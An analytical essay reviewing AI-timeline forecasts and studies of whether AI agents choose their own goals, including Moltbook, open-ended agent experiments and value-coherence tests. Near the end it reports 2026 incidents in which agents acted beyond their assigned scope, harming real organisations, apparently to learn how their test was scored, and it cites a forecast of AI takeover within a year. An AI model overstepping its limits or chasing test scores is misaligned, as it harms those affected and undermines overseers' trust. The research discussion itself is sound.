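*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 people who had published at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and also "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from anyone, and its figures below come from its question list of 26 July 2026. The AI Futures Project is Kokotajlo's group, which published AI 2027 and updated its forecast after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz disagrees with that update in a newsletter post, *Quickly, There's No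 Time*.

| Forecast and date | What has to happen | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2,778 AI researchers, for both AI Impacts questions | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | As above | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel; superforecasters | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
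| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes a fixed set of tests | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes a harder set | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | A small forecasting team | At least even odds for 2027, as Mowshowitz's disagreement implies |
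| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | One writer | Under 50% for 2027, "but not so far under" |

The strangest result is the 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts rows. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the same population of researchers expected the occupations milestone much later. They may have pictured a laboratory demonstration for tasks and something like a robot nurse for occupations, although the survey asked about what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The change of wording moved the answer by more than most of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics. The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the researchers had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

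Both surveys' dates depend on conditions, which account for more of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall chance must reach 50% later than that. Strictly, one shouldn't multiply medians taken from different people's answers, but the direction is right. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

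Metaculus forecasts for two questions with "general AI" in their names are four years apart, partly because the harder question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system that did brilliant AI research but had no robotic hands would fail that test, though hands would matter little for a software explosion. The AI Futures Project can therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 and robot nurses much later without contradiction.

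Definitions explain much, but not all, of the gap between the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about office work of all kinds, and a machine that fully automated AI research in 2027 would presumably learn other office work before 2050. Someone who accepted both dates would have to believe in a very slow take-off. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

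The surveys contain little about the explosion itself, but in 2016, before language models could do any research, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for one is "broadly correct". In the survey's version of the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the researchers who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Exactly half therefore gave it at least roughly even odds.

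The 2023 survey also asked which traits some AI systems would have by 2043, including taking actions to gain power. About 82% of respondents thought it likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, the highest share for any trait. Of the traits listed, this is the closest to choosing subgoals. This is the only forecast here that is directly about how machines will pursue goals. The question doesn't mention a take-off, so most of these researchers could expect inventive machines by 2043 without taking any view on the singularity.

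### Dates that people gave long ago

Some forecasts of the singularity are now old enough to check. In 1993, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by 2023, but his wider range has a few years left and no longer seems far-fetched.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, by which he meant a year when machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He has kept those dates, and serious forecasters now give both earlier and later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI at the level of top professionals in 2050, five years after his date for the singularity. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research in 2027, two years before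 his date for human-level AI.

This doesn't show that his method of extending smooth curves is sound, because a forecaster can get close to the right year for a poor reason. But the record counts against dismissing a take-off just because people have predicted it before, since some of those predictions were for about now.

### Changes of mind in November 2026

Several forecasters had already noticed that their forecasts were too cautious. On 14 January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being under 40. By 5 March, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor reached about five. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since METR's suite has few very long tasks and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66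 hours. But after seven weeks, she thought her forecast already looked much too conservative.

METR's assessment then changed the views of a larger group. Its own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project and Patel shortened their timelines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who now think that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's record of how much research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

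The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. He thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Unlike the other forecasts, his requires a view about machine goals as well as speed, because an AI that takes over is pursuing something the people in charge didn't ask for. METR's assessment is evidence about the speed of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals the machines will have.

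Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but is less impressed by them. He says Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months, and anyone who made a big change in November should have made most of it earlier. He notes that METR's result puts events several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That scenario has algorithmic progress running at three times its unaided speed in January 2027, so Cotra's estimate of 2 to 3 times for October 2026 is between roughly on schedule and a few months early.

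He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. When a process feeds on itself, a small change in its estimated acceleration can change the projected date a lot.

The November forecasts are mostly responses to the same assessment, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. That assessment covers one company, measures progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check, and leaves out most of its best evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, for instance because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, much of the new agreement is wrong for the same reason.

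## Whether present systems already set goals of their own

No take-off has happened yet, unless the acceleration at Anthropic turns out to be the start of one, so today's AI systems are evidence about P(G given not T), the chance that machines set their own goals if no take-off comes. There is good evidence that these systems choose subgoals and almost none that they revise their final goals. Between these two cases is a lot of behavior that looks like goal-setting but is explained by the agents' instructions.

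### Subgoals

AI systems now routinely choose their own subgoals. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests can measure. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works unattended. An agent that finishes such a task has chosen most of the steps itself, as the coding agents that repair programs do.

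The subgoals are real even if the models learned the steps from records of people doing similar work, an explanation Erden could also give. A better reason for caution is that people often help with the planning. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI agents, reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

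### Tasks within a broad mandate

If machines choose their own tasks anywhere, they probably do so in the laboratories that build them. Anthropic rates its own AI research on a scale of automation levels, and in September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work at this level, which Anthropic calls AL4, and we can't tell from the figure who chose the projects. An AI could lead a battery laboratory's search for a cheaper electrolyte without ever being asked whether electrolytes were the right thing to work on. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily tell how generous they are.

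Anthropic's June report suggests that people were still choosing what to research. According to The Decoder, the company described three possible futures and placed itself in the one where AI makes research far more efficient but humans keep control of its direction. A summary by gentic.news says that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks had risen 50 percentage points to 76% by May, but that people were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognizing a dead end.

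OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurement, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

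The company also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker support for OpenAI's claim than it seems, because the company measured the amount of text, and a decision about what to study next year can fit into one sentence while the resulting code may run to thousands of lines. Counting who proposed each project and how often people rejected the agents' proposals would be more informative.

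METR's reviewers likewise found people still directing the research at Anthropic, but control can weaken without anyone giving it up. The Decoder mentions that human code review had already become a bottleneck there. A researcher who approves forty of an agent's suggestions a day still makes the final decision on each, but she considers only the suggestions the agent has selected.

In an outside experiment, *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested more directly how models choose tasks. They built four imaginary public-service offices out of computer files, including a hospital planning its wards and a city allocating a budget. They hid unfinished business in the files, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records, and told ten models, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

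Nine of the ten models mentioned at least one of the problems in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The other nine were mostly small or fairly old, so their inaction may be a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 would do. Sonnet 4.5's runs at least show that a model can turn a vague mandate into a task, though people supplied the office, the files and the instruction to find something to do.

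### Agents with no task at all

An unintended final goal should be easier to detect in a system that has no assigned task to mask it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI without a task, three times each for ten cycles. Each agent could write to a memory and send messages to a human operator. At the end of each cycle, it wrote a note that became the starting point for the next. The instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

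All 18 runs fell into one of three patterns:

- In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One began by reading up on ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave "negative pheromones" to warn others away, wrote the code, and then found four mistakes in it.
- In four, it ran experiments on itself. One agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better test.
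- In seven, it philosophized about its own nature.

Every run of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and every run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely reflect the models' training. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session, although each could have asked the operator for either.

The consistency is less impressive because Szeider had turned the randomness in the models' output nearly off, so three runs of one model should resemble each other. Grok 4, however, had the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns. The agents also weren't entirely without a task. The instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was doing as it was told. The choice of ants was the agent's own in a modest sense,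 since nobody had mentioned ants, but it was closer to picking a task within a mandate than to having a final goal.

Kozachek and Srivastava ran a larger test, though with somewhat different instructions and mostly weaker models. Besides the request to see what needed doing, they gave their ten models three more open-ended prompts, the shortest of which was "Do what you want." In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each, the agents read the office records 96.9% of the time, but in 80.3% of the runs they reached the turn limit without writing a file. Only 18.7% led to a product or a self-chosen task, and some of the products were worthless. In one typical run, a small Llama model spent 36 turns listing the contents of folders, created four empty ones, and wrote three similar filler files.

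When the researchers asked for a summary of the files instead, 86% of runs produced something. So most of the models could use the tools but lacked a reason to. In nearly a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The experiment gave it no way to write to a user, so some of the runs counted as idle might otherwise have led to the agent asking what to do.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's, it spent all three runs on experiments and philosophy. In Kozachek and Srivastava's barest setting, which had almost no files to work on, only 10.7% of its open-ended runs yielded a product or a self-chosen task. The scoring explains part of the difference, because the second study would count a run as idle if it produced philosophy but no files. The instructions probably explain much of the rest. If a model had a strong final goal of its own, its behavior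 should depend less on whether a stranger had told it to explore.

The six agents in the OpenLife experiment ran far longer, for about twelve weeks, and messages they started themselves came to outnumber their replies to people and to each other. Each agent also developed its own concerns over time, which Masumori and colleagues call a difference in concerns and behavior, not a stable personality. The instructions matter here too, because the researchers changed the defaults in the underlying software, OpenClaw. Those defaults included the statement "You have no independent goals" and had each agent keep quiet when it had nothing to do.

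### Moltbook

The agents in the best-known case of machines apparently setting their own goals also ran on OpenClaw. Moltbook, a discussion forum exclusively for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "takeoff-adjacent".

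Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, asked how much of this the agents had done without prompting. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 people were running the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and journalists had found that a person could post under any agent's name. Li's method relies on timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post can do so at any time. For each account, Li calculated

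coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account whose posts are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart scores about 0.2. If three posts follow within minutes of the first and the next comes 15 hours later, the score is well over 1.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The agent probably ran by itself | 15.3% |
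| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | A person probably stepped in | 54.8% |

After a security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were paying close attention to the irregular accounts.

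Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and one was mixed. Most of the conversation was shallow, and four closely coordinated accounts wrote 32% of all the comments.

The percentages are rough, because fewer than a fifth of the accounts in the data had posted often enough to classify, and an agent might post irregularly because its computer kept crashing. Markers of human involvement in the text of the posts, such as advertising, didn't match the timing at all. Li takes this to mean that the markers and the timing measure different things. That may be right, but it leaves the shutdown as the main support for the method. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious and says that public traces alone can't settle how much people had prompted. Some researchers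 assumed the opposite of Li's result. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop.

Even perfect timing data wouldn't show whose goals the agents had. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that each agent followed files in which its owner had set out its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The site supplied further instruction files, which *Form Without Function* (2026) treats as a separate layer governing what the agents do. An agent could therefore preach Crustafarianism every four hours without further human input, because a person had told it in January to be religious and fond of lobsters. Moltbook showed that many agents can talk to each other for weeks, but it had little to do with a singularity, since nothing on the site improved the underlying models.

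### Whether models have stable preferences

A system with an unintended final goal should pursue the same thing on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of stability in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, and then checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

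P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a difference into a probability. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and both spreads are about 0.7, the language model should choose A 84% of the time. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) summarizes the main finding, such a scale fits the choices of larger models better, which suggests that larger models have more coherent values.

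If this holds up, coherent goals would come from ordinary scaling, without a take-off. The mundane explanation is that human writing already contains a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes, with saving lives above finding a parking space, for example, and a better model of human writing will reproduce that ranking more accurately.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a scale to a fixed list of choices. They think real values should carry over to new cases. Someone who prefers a long-lasting battery to a cheap one should also prefer an even longer-lasting battery to the same cheap one. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passes if it never chooses a stronger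 version less often than a weaker one.

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped a lot. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the middle-sized model beat the largest both with and without reasoning.

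The test is harsher than it looks from the percentages, as Ajayi and colleagues admit. A single dip, even from 50% to 48%, fails the whole series. Seven versions make six steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the series. GPT-5.4 Mini's score is therefore compatible with fairly orderly preferences. The lack of a steady rise with size is harder to explain this way, because every model faced the same test. But three models from one family are too few to show how scale affects the results in general.

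Both studies also rely on questionnaire answers, which a model may not act on. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a paper on this question whose conclusion is in its title, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Until someone shows that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly when nobody has asked it to, it seems safer to call the rankings preferences than goals.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

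Another approach starts from mistakes. A model with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time, whereas a confused model should go wrong in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the scatter. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if they are all scatter.

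The share of scatter grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It also held within a single question, where longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which one would not expect from a system with a firm goal of staying in operation.

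In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as scattered or more so. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements, partly because error-incoherence is a ratio. If a small model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 3, incoherence rises from 40% to 75% even though both kinds of error have shrunk. The ratio could just as easily fall while a model became safer. The method also records whether answers vary, but varied answers can serve a single goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night.

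The result about longer reasoning can be reconciled with the finding by Ajayi and colleagues that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget reduces incoherence somewhat. Reasoning helps, but when a model reasons for unusually long on an attempt, its reasoning has often gone wrong. Both studies cast doubt on the idea that greater ability by itself makes a system more single-minded. Neither covers the strongest models of late 2026.

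### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their agents acted outside their assigned scope, sometimes harming real organizations. These are the most worrying cases of machines doing what nobody asked for, but they don't establish that any agent had acquired a new final goal. METR investigated the July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how their test would be scored.

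This could be overzealous pursuit of a given goal. People had set the agents a test, and knowing how it is scored helps in doing well on it. It could also mean that training had left the agents with high scores as a final goal, as in the imaginary battery system that cares about its test results and not about batteries. Both explanations predict the same behavior during a test. Telling them apart would require a case where a high score conflicts with doing the job well, the agent knows this, and nobody would mind a low score. If the agent still pursued the score, that would be much better evidence of an unintended final goal. For now, overzealousness is the simpler explanation, and the clearest examples of unintended goals are still small systems like the CoinRun agent, which researchers trained in a way meant to produce such goals.

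### Revising final goals

None of these experiments shows a system revising a final goal, and none was designed to test for this. Szeider's agents dropped one topic for another, but their aim throughout could still have been to follow an instruction to explore. An OpenLife agent rewrote its description of itself, but that description is a text file that may have little to do with what the system pursues.

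To get good evidence that a system sets its own goals, researchers would first have to establish that it had a particular final goal, by showing that it pursued this goal across many situations, even when doing so hindered its other aims. The system would then have to learn something about the world, conclude from it that the goal wasn't worth having, and pursue something else from then on, without anyone having retrained it or hinted at the answer in the meantime. Even the first step is difficult. If a model's preferences shift when someone rewords a question, or its answers about being disconnected change from one attempt to the next, a researcher who sees it pursue something new can't tell whether it has revised a goal or never had a settled one.
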